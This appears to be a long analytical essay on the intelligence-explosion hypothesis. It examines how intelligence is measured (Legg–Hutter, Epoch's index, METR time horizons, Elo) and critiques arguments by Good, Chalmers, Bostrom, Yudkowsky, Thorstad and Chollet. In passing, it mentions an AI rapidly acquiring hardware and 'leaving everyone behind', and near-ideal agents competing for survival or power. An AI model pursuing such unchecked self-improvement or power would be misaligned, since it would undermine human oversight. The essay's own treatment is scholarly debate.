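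Machine learning shows how little the worst case can matter in practice. Fortnow predicted that if P equalled NP, learning would become easy and near-perfect vision and translation "trivial" (quoted in a newsgroup post by cplxphil, 2009, *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem*). AI systems have since become very good at both, though no one has shown that P equals NP. Breaking codes is the main exception, because cryptographers choose problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones.

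## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can grow without limit

With its extra computation, a planet-sized machine would forecast the weather somewhat further ahead than a single data centre, but it would still only draw at draughts against perfect play. To call it more intelligent overall, we have to combine results like these into one judgement. Both hypotheses assume that we can. They also assume that intelligence has an order, which determines which of two systems is more intelligent, a scale, which determines by how much, and no upper limit, or at least none that machines would soon reach.

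The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which of them scratches which, but its numbers don't measure how much harder one mineral is than another. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, yet corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) compares this to IQ, which measures how far a person is from the average of a reference group. Someone with an IQ of 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 70, because nobody has defined what "twice" would mean. Brock relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it consist of smaller amounts, as with length. Michell objected that psychologists had assigned numbers to intelligence without first finding out whether it has this structure.

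Altman's rule requires a scale with equal units, since each tenfold increase in resources is supposed to give the same gain in intelligence. Musk's "million times the intelligence of all of humanity" is a ratio, so it also requires a true zero. The two statements can describe the same machine, even though they looked incompatible. If intelligence *I* depends on resources *R* as *I* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *R*, then 10 raised to the power *I*/*b* is proportional to *R*. Anyone who calls that number "intelligence" can say that a million times the resources gives a million times the intelligence.

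Money has both equal units and a zero, and some companies have used it as a measure. Brock cites press reports that OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft treated artificial general intelligence as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. But prices also depend on demand. Brock points out that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates.

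### A measure with a maximum

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into the formula

Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ *V*,

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.

- Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of an agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
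- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in a particular environment, which is never more than 1.
- *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference computer.
- 2⁻ᴷ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count most.

One of their environments offers rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in successive rounds, but only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that alternates between two actions gets almost all of the reward, one that repeats the same action gets none, and one that acts at random gets about half. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have a very low Υ because it could only play chess.

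The weights add up to at most 1, and so does the reward in each environment, so Υ can never exceed 1 and an explosion to infinity is impossible on this measure. The maximum score is achieved by AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* in general. Machines could still improve forever by getting closer to AIXI's score, so the measure is compatible with a weaker reading of "without limit", in which there is always a better machine to build.

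Even if a measure of intelligence is bounded, the remaining improvements may still be important. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in Υ might decide which one survives or gains power. He doubts that people are close to the top of the scale, but says he can't rule it out.

The weights are the most controversial part. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, although almost all environments take more. It proposes ranking agents without scoring them,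 using a method that treats each environment as a vote for the agent that does better in it.

The choice of reference computer causes a worse problem. Changing it alters *K* by at most a constant number of bits, which Legg and Hutter considered minor, but a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 10³⁰. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one fixed policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. On some reference computers, this environment has such a short description that it dominates the score. With a suitable choice of reference computer, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, while an AIXI designed for a different reference computer scores near the minimum. The formula therefore can't rank agents until someone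 picks a reference computer, and nobody has found a natural choice.

### Faster minds and better minds

Extra computation can make a mind faster without making it better. Hutter imagines a society of minds living inside a computer, watched by people outside. If the computer speeds up everything in the society equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. The people outside see the society accelerate until they can't follow it. Eventually they might see only noise, since perfectly compressed information looks random.

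If the extra computation goes into more inhabitants, none of them becomes faster or more intelligent, though the society as a whole might. The closest case to a gain in intelligence is an agent that speeds up while its surroundings don't. It has more time to think between observations, so it should make better decisions, up to the limit of what anyone could infer from the same information.

Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might go unobserved, because the inhabitants wouldn't experience it as individuals and outsiders would lose the ability to recognise it. This seems too pessimistic, because outsiders can judge a machine's results without following its thoughts. They can check a proof they could never have found, as they did with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and they can test whether a new drug works. They would struggle with results that are as hard to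 check as to produce.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which separates it even further from computing power. Ord describes this as capability per unit of input, where the inputs can include training data, built-in knowledge and compute. The definition fits Sutskever's complaint about models that need a hundred times as much practice as a talented student.

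If compute is one of the inputs, Chollet's definition makes the size hypothesis false almost automatically. By Altman's rule, a planet-sized machine would gain far less in capability than in compute. It would be more capable than a single data centre but far less intelligent, because its capability per unit of compute would be far lower. The explosion hypothesis fits the definition better, because improved methods raise capability per unit of input. Even so, the efficiency of learning has a ceiling for many skills, because no method can learn more from data, such as the records of a small drug trial, than the data contain.

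### The measures in use

AI researchers mostly avoid defining intelligence and measure performance on tasks. Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks, on the assumption that a model's score on each one follows an S-shaped curve,

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Fitting all the curves together gives every model a single number. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so the zero is meaningless, and a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80.

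Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the index, but this depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A somewhat different S-curve might fit the scores about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but with different gaps between them.

The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half of the time. Task length is judged by how long a skilled person takes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks range from small software operations to machine-learning research, and METR ran each model about eight times on each task. METR (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

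When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, the best models' 12-point gain between November 2025 and September 2026 amounts to a fivefold increase in time horizon. Progress that is linear on the index would be exponential on METR's graph.

Both measures work less well for the strongest models. By January 2026 METR had few tasks left that the newest models failed, which made the results sensitive to small decisions. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes it as adding much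 longer tasks and some that require judgement. One of these tasks was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful.

In the same month, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. Comparing one model with another is easier, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in schoolchildren in 1904. This pattern supports a rough ranking of the models but doesn't determine how far apart they are.

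### Straight lines and exponentials in chess

Chess has an excellent measure of ability, the Elo rating, but people still disagree about what kind of progress it shows. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has odds of 10 to the power *d*/400, with a draw counting as half a win. An advantage of 100 points gives odds of 1.8 to 1, or 64 per cent of the points.

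In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against the explosion hypothesis on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. The Elo ratings of chess programs had risen almost linearly for over three decades, by about 50 points a year, while computers and algorithms improved exponentially. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a linear rise in a program's rating means its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

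| Years of progress | Gain in Elo rating | Odds against the original program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 500 | 18 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 to 1 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 5,600 to 1 |

Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponentially better designers made only linearly better designs. If intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a time *T* it will have grown roughly like *T* log *T*, which is only slightly faster than linearly. Felten concluded that Good was not justified in saying an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

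Ord replies to arguments of this kind, though he doesn't name Felten. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, their strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds. Chess programs have improved exponentially in strength, and it's unclear whether Elo or strength better describes their progress.

Felten had already answered this in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, but argued that Elo is the natural choice for chess. Officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into 200-point classes. This shows that Elo is convenient for classifying people, but Felten's argument needs a scale for machines that design machines, and there is little evidence here that Elo is the right one.

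Whether Felten's equation describes slow or fast growth depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If intelligence *I* grows like *T* log *T*, then *eᴵ* grows like *T* to the power *T*, which eventually overtakes every exponential. The same machines, improving on the same dates, would make almost linear progress on the first scale and super-exponential progress on the second. Felten is right that Good needed a premise about how quickly improvements become harder to find, but Felten's example can't show that growth would be slow until someone justifies the scale.

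By contrast, every scale has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten explains how to estimate the rating of a perfect player. A program that makes one mistake every two games plays half of its games perfectly. Even if it loses all the others, it gets at least a quarter of the points against a perfect opponent, so its rating is within about 200 points of the perfect player's. Felten cited an estimate of around 3,600 for perfect play, when the best programs were rated 3,400 to 3,500. Programs have since passed 3,600 on some public rating lists, so the ceiling may be higher than that estimate.

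### Infinities that depend on the measure

Some conclusions about growth don't depend on choosing between Elo and strength. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. A number and its logarithm are similar, for example. The same growth can be linear on one similar measure and exponential on another, but if it is singular on one, meaning that it passes every finite level before some fixed date, it is singular on all of them. Ord's theorem about when feedback produces singular growth therefore gives the same answer for all similar measures. Felten's equation gives no singularity on either the Elo or the strength scale.

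The average time between failures can grow without limit, even though reliability cannot exceed 100 per cent. A system that gets a fraction *r* of its tasks right makes a mistake once every 1/(1 − *r*) tasks on average, which is once in 100 tasks at 99 per cent reliability and once in 1,000 at 99.9 per cent. If reliability rises steadily and reaches 100 per cent, the time between failures becomes infinite at that moment, although the system has only stopped making mistakes.

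Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the coordinates and that nothing physical becomes infinite there. Hutter had given a similar example from chess, in which a program's intelligence, *I*, rises steadily from 0 to a maximum of 1. If intelligence is measured by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, it becomes infinite at the end. He found the original scale more plausible, because a program just short of perfection is only slightly worse than a perfect one.

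METR's time horizon could go to infinity in much the same way. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, and that the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no maximum either. Its S-shaped curves reach 100 per cent only at infinite capability, so a model with perfect scores on every benchmark would have no finite best-fitting value until Epoch AI added a test it could fail.

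Even if one measure became infinite, others could stay finite. Ord gives the example of an AI system with unlimited effective compute. Such a system might solve every problem whose answer a program can check, but remain worse than people at tasks whose results nobody can score cleanly.

### Whether vagueness defeats the hypotheses

In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, published on April Fools' Day, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parody the view that "more intelligent than humans" means nothing because measures of intelligence conflict. They apply the same reasoning to size, asking whether a machine reaches "human-level largeness" when it matches a person's height, weight or volume, or perhaps the logarithm of girth times the square of height. Since there are infinitely many measures and nobody has specified one, they declare that predictions of machines larger than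 people are "not even wrong".

The joke works because a container ship is larger than a person by any measure anyone would use. Good's ultraintelligent machine would beat everyone at every intellectual activity, so it would be more intelligent than we are however we weighted the activities. The objection therefore doesn't rule out the idea of superhuman intelligence.

The size hypothesis easily passes the same test. A planet covered in data centres could match Abilene at any task by giving the task to one site of the same size and leaving the others idle. It would therefore be at least as capable at everything and better at some things, such as searching more combinations for a solution. By any measure that counts only results, it would be more intelligent. How much more intelligent remains in dispute, and answering that requires a scale.

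The comparison with size doesn't help with questions about how fast intelligence could grow. If a ship doubles in length and keeps its shape, its volume goes up eightfold. Length, area and volume are powers of one another, so when one grows exponentially, they all do. Rival measures of ability are often logarithms or exponentials of one another, so whether ability grows exponentially, as the explosion hypothesis predicts, can depend on the measure. The parody therefore defends the claim that machines could become more intelligent than people, but not the claim that they could become a million times more intelligent, or that their intelligence would grow exponentially.

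One version of the explosion hypothesis requires only that we can rank AI systems from worse to better and measure the time taken to get from one to another. Suppose that human researchers working alone would take 12 months to get from one system to a particular better one, and that with AI's help they take six. AI has then doubled the pace, whether we describe the systems by Elo, odds or points on an index, because the start and the finish are the same. The hypothesis can then be that this factor keeps rising as the systems improve. That claim has a definite meaning and could turn out to be false, although the factor could also rise without any explosion if each improvement became much harder to find. The claim is difficult to test because nobody can observe how long the researchers would have taken alone.

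## Good's argument and its missing premises

Good had no data on how much AI systems speed up AI research. He started from a definition and one observation about design, and inferred that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) dates the idea to a 1959 paper by Good, but later writers mostly discuss the 1965 version. The 1965 argument has seven steps when written out in full.

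1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine therefore surpasses every person at designing machines.
4. It can therefore design a better machine than people can.
5. It can therefore design a better machine than itself.
6. Its successor can do the same, and so can every later machine.
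7. Machine intelligence therefore explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are sound, but step 4 needs another premise. Good's machine surpasses every individual, but companies employ thousands of researchers to design AI systems. A machine slightly better than the best engineer might still design worse systems than the best thousand engineers, unless many copies of it could work together.

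Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 either, because a machine that can improve on human designs may itself be better than any human design, and so may not be able to improve on itself. Chalmers closes this gap for the first machine by assuming that people designed it. If it can design something better than people can, it can then design something better than itself. This argument no longer works if earlier AI systems helped with the design, because the new machine would then have to be a better designer than the people and those systems together.

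For step 6, Good wrote in his abstract that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". This describes the repetition but does not justify it, because a successor could be better at everything except design. Suppose that more intelligent machines are always better designers. Let *f*(*I*) be the intelligence of the best machine that a designer of intelligence *I* can produce. If the first machine builds a more intelligent one, then *I*₂ = *f*(*I*₁) is greater than *I*₁. It follows that *f*(*I*₂) is greater than *f*(*I*₁), which is *I*₂, so the third machine is more intelligent than the second. The same reasoning applies to every later machine.

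Even then, step 7 doesn't follow.

### Rising for ever without getting far

The table shows two series of machines. In both, more intelligent machines are better designers, and every machine designs one better than itself.

| Generation | *f*(*I*) = 1 + *I*/2 | *f*(*I*) = 2*I* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 1,024 |

In the first series each gain is half the previous one, so intelligence never reaches 2. If 1 is the human level, the machines would still be less than twice as intelligent as people after a million generations of self-improvement. McDermott raised this problem of shrinking gains alongside his argument from P versus NP.

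Shrinking gains don't always impose a ceiling. If the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, intelligence eventually passes every level, though it takes more than 12,000 generations to pass 10. When there is a ceiling, it can be very high. If each gain is 99 per cent of the one before, the total approaches a hundred times the first gain.

Growth also depends on how long each generation takes. If intelligence doubles with each generation but each generation takes twice as long as the last, intelligence reaches 2 after one year, 4 after three years and 8 after seven, which is linear growth. If generations get shorter instead, the result is a speed explosion. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third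 six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physics would stop this at some point. The first series in the table wouldn't reach 2 even after infinitely many generations.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt the argument with three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI, probably within centuries. The second is that AI more intelligent than any person, which he calls AI+, will follow within decades. The third is that within further decades there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. All three assume that nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build successors, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

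The extendible method that McDermott attacked supports only the second premise. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible because, as Chalmers remarks, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain into a computer more accurately wouldn't make it more intelligent either. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve the learning method or run it for longer.

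Chalmers's third premise relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If δ is the gap between the first AI+ and its creator, each later machine must exceed its creator by at least δ. In terms of the function above, *f*(*I* + δ) must be at least *f*(*I*) + δ, so the graph of *f* needs a slope of at least 1. In the table, the slope is one half for the first series and two for the second.

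Without the thesis, intelligence could rise in every generation and still level off. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains start at 10 per cent and halve each generation, it never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of machine, and only for enough generations to reach AI++.

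His evidence for it is thin. He points out that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet this was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were available. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Turing's machines also had no obvious ability to design anything, so they can't show that design ability grows from one generation to the next.

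In his reply to critics, Chalmers recounts a parody from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we train to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, yet hardly anyone expects its conclusion. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and human brains limit how much any pupil can learn. Designing AI may well be different, but we would need evidence about AI to show that.

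Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. An ability such as programming could amplify itself, and other abilities would grow to the extent that they correlate with it, though how strongly they correlate is a separate question. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability, so programming could improve explosively while political judgement, for example, hardly improved.

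### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes the process with an equation, which Thorstad quotes:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort going into AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If machines do the design work, optimisation power grows in proportion to their intelligence, so intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant. Bostrom also considers the case where recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. In his example, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

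The equation can't be false, because recalcitrance is defined as the effort divided by the gain. Similarly, the distance a car travels always equals the fuel it burns divided by the fuel it burns per kilometre. We can use this to predict how far the car will travel on its next journey only if we know in advance how much fuel it will burn per kilometre.

Optimisation power can be partly measured by counting researchers, salaries and chips. Weighting them by quality is harder, especially when the researchers are machines whose intelligence is at issue. Nobody can measure recalcitrance until the gain has happened, and even then the result depends on the unit of intelligence.

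Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, shows how much the unit matters. Bostrom supposed that AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, so recalcitrance must have been falling. Thorstad replies that effort wasn't constant. The research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so he concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

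This is correct for each doubling, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit of intelligence. Doubling every two years for those 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, so the number added each year also grew about three-million-fold. Effort grew only eighteenfold, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen almost as fast as Bostrom assumed. If intelligence were proportional to the logarithm of that number, recalcitrance would have risen eighteenfold.

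It is also unclear whose effort to count. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that computing has become cheaper partly because of technological progress outside the hardware industry, so the evidence for declining recalcitrance is ambiguous.

### Yudkowsky's reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve its own thinking, by acquiring hardware or finding better algorithms. He illustrates these "returns on cognitive reinvestment" with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

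Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled about every 1,160 generations. Each doubling took two minutes because the reaction relied on a small share of neutrons that appear after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, too, the time each generation takes could matter as much as the return.

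Yudkowsky uses *k* to sort the positions in the debate.

- With *k* below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Suppose the gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work put in. An AI that puts in 1,000 units gains 3, and reinvesting those 3 raises the gain only to 3.0013.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, and people have some time to react.
- With *k* far above 1 and short generations, an AI rewrites its software or acquires more hardware within days or weeks, and soon leaves everyone behind.

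He favours the last position, mainly because of his reading of human evolution. In the table's two series, *k* corresponds to the ratio of each gain to the one before, which is one half in the first series and two in the second. Yudkowsky has therefore restated Chalmers's missing premise in a form that is easier to test. But Fermi could calculate *k* because he understood neutrons and uranium, and Yudkowsky accepts that nobody understands thinking that well. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its growth curves and specify which historical observations would rule them out.

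Yudkowsky also argues that Good's first premise is stronger than necessary. A machine could start an explosion by being very good at computer science, even if it were bad at persuading people. This makes the starting point easier to reach, but *k* still has to be high enough afterwards.

### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad questions the claim that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He regards this as an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is possible but has a low probability before we look at the evidence, and argues that its defenders haven't provided the strong evidence it needs. In a working-paper version, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible", but in the published paper he calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend.

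Rapid growth often stops. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued, but the population is now a little over eight billion.

AI progress may slow because good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. Machines that replaced human researchers would still be left with the harder discoveries.

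However, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't rule out an explosion if the supply of researchers grows fast enough. Better AI systems can do more AI research, whereas new drugs don't discover further drugs. By Thorstad's own figures, the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law grew by about 7 per cent a year, while transistors per chip grew by about 41 per cent. If the chips had done the research, and research capacity had grown in line with transistor numbers, the available effort would have grown much faster than the effort needed.

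That reply holds only if chips could have done all the work. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger here. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, as in Amdahl's law. Better chips need new factories and mines as well as new ideas. Physical limits matter too, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. These limits guarantee that growth will end, but intelligence could rise far above the human level before it does.

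Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, where exponentially more computing power brought at best linear improvement. He challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure that has risen exponentially. METR's time horizon, which has grown exponentially since 2019, is a good candidate. But developers also used exponentially more compute over those years, so this growth doesn't show that returns are proportional to compute. Some of Thorstad's linear trends could also become exponential on a different scale, as with Elo ratings in chess.

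Thorstad shows that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has established sustained explosive growth. His arguments are weaker against a short burst of growth. He accepts that declining research productivity may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Even a short burst could be dangerous if it started near the human level.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the environment

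In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that a mind can't become arbitrarily intelligent by improving its brain alone, because intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. He wrote that a clever child raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He also argued that it takes a civilisation to design AI, and that an AI couldn't do this alone any more than a person can.

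Yudkowsky replied in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that nobody disputes that learning needs some experience, but that this doesn't show it needs enough to slow an AI down much. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. He also argued that we can learn little about machines from differences between people, because even von Neumann's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than normal.

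Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky convincingly replies that the real world has patterns that minds can exploit. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss. But real-world patterns usually continue, and a simple rule that learns from past tosses would put the chance of another head at 99.9 per cent. Some minds can exploit many more of these patterns than others; people, for example, can work on the Moon, while octopuses can't.

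AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. The rules of Go gave it a perfect simulation of its environment, so it could play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer. An AI improving its own software might get similarly fast feedback on some tasks, but testing many of its ideas would require training large models. Progress on drugs or factories would be limited much more by the time that physical experiments and construction take.

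In discussing civilisation, Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. This shows that one strong mind can beat a crowd at a task that is hard to divide among people, but AI research is much easier to divide.

Chollet's strongest argument is that bottlenecks prevent self-improving systems from growing exponentially in practice. Science has many more researchers and better tools than a century ago, yet by his account it progresses at a roughly linear pace. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracy. He points out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks, which refutes Chollet's general claim. It doesn't support an explosion, since the economy grows by only a few per cent a year. Yudkowsky also guesses that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might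 make progress 50 times faster. If so, bottlenecks would waste 95 per cent of the extra speed, but the remaining gain would still be huge.

### The premise that makes the argument valid

Chalmers's version with a fixed difference δ is enough for superintelligence, given enough generations, but not for an explosion. If each machine is δ more intelligent than the last and every generation takes a year, intelligence grows linearly. For exponential growth, the premise must be that each machine builds, within a fixed time, a successor at least *r* times as intelligent as itself, where *r* is a fixed number greater than 1. Good's conclusion then follows for as long as the premise holds. With *r* at 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, or about half a century at one generation a year and about four years at one a month.

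This premise is sufficient but not necessary, because gains can shrink slowly and still add up to a great deal. But the argument does need some empirical premise about the size and timing of the gains. The machines that never reach 2 can satisfy Good's definition and every step up to the sixth, so analyzing the words "intelligence" and "design" cannot rule them out. Good was therefore wrong to call the explosion unquestionable, though he may have been right to expect it.

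Whether *r* stays fixed depends on the scale, so the time it takes to get from one particular system to a better one is a better test. Even then, researchers can observe only existing generations, so their results could support a forecast about the next two or three machines much better than one about the forty-ninth.

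## Mathematical results on machines that design machines

Mathematicians can prove whether a machine can build a better one, but only after they define "better". Each generation can improve on the last forever if "better" means proving more theorems, but a closed series of machines hardly improves at all if it means containing more information. None of these results gives the growth rate that Good's argument needs.

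### Von Neumann's threshold

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, John von Neumann described two seemingly obvious beliefs that contradict each other. The first is that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently needs a complete description of it as well as assembly instructions. The second is that living things have had more complicated descendants for billions of years.

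Arthur Burks published the lectures in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Von Neumann resolves the conflict with an imaginary machine that floats among loose parts, such as girders, switches and muscles. It carries a tape that describes what to build, and it has three units.

- The constructor reads a description and builds whatever it describes.
- The copier duplicates a description without interpreting it.
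- The controller runs the other two units and gives the new machine a copy of the tape.

If the tape describes these three units, the machine builds a replica of itself. The copier duplicates the tape, so the tape doesn't have to include a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on without end.

If the tape also describes an extra device, the offspring has a device that its parent lacked. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, explains that offspring can therefore perform more complex tasks than their parents. But the plan for the extra device has to come from a source such as an engineer or a lucky random change to the tape.

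Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size, which he guessed was in the millions of parts, can build only simpler machines. Above that size, construction "can become explosive", with each machine building others that are more complex and more capable. His design shows that a machine can build another that is no less complex than itself, but the explosion was a conjecture. He had no exact definition of "complication", which he described loosely as "the potentiality to do things".

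In software, self-reproduction takes far fewer parts. A Python program that prints its own text can be about 30 characters long. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace this to Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that there are programs that can obtain their own code and compute with it. They hypothesize that language models, too, have a threshold, and that lasting self-improvement requires a model to form and use a nearly complete description of itself. Kleene's theorem doesn't determine how much self-knowledge a language model needs.

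Hintze (2026) built a small version of von Neumann's design in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. The "genome" was a 1,791-byte program that trained a new language model to recite the genome. The new model then wrote it out for the next generation, and its mistakes were the mutations. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal. Other versions tolerated some mutations, and selection improved them. When the model's own weights served as the genome, however, lineages broke down, stopped changing, or adapted slightly and then stalled. Reproduction with variation was therefore not enough for sustained improvement. The original genome also came from Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable designer.

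### Myhill's theorem provers

In "The abstract theory of self-reproduction" (1964), the logician John Myhill showed how to construct a theorem-proving machine whose offspring can prove everything it can and more. The same is true of every later generation.

- *T*₀ consists of the usual axioms of arithmetic.
- *T*₁ consists of *T*₀ and the statement that *T*₀ is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1.
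- *T*₂ consists of *T*₁ and the statement that *T*₁ is consistent, and so on.

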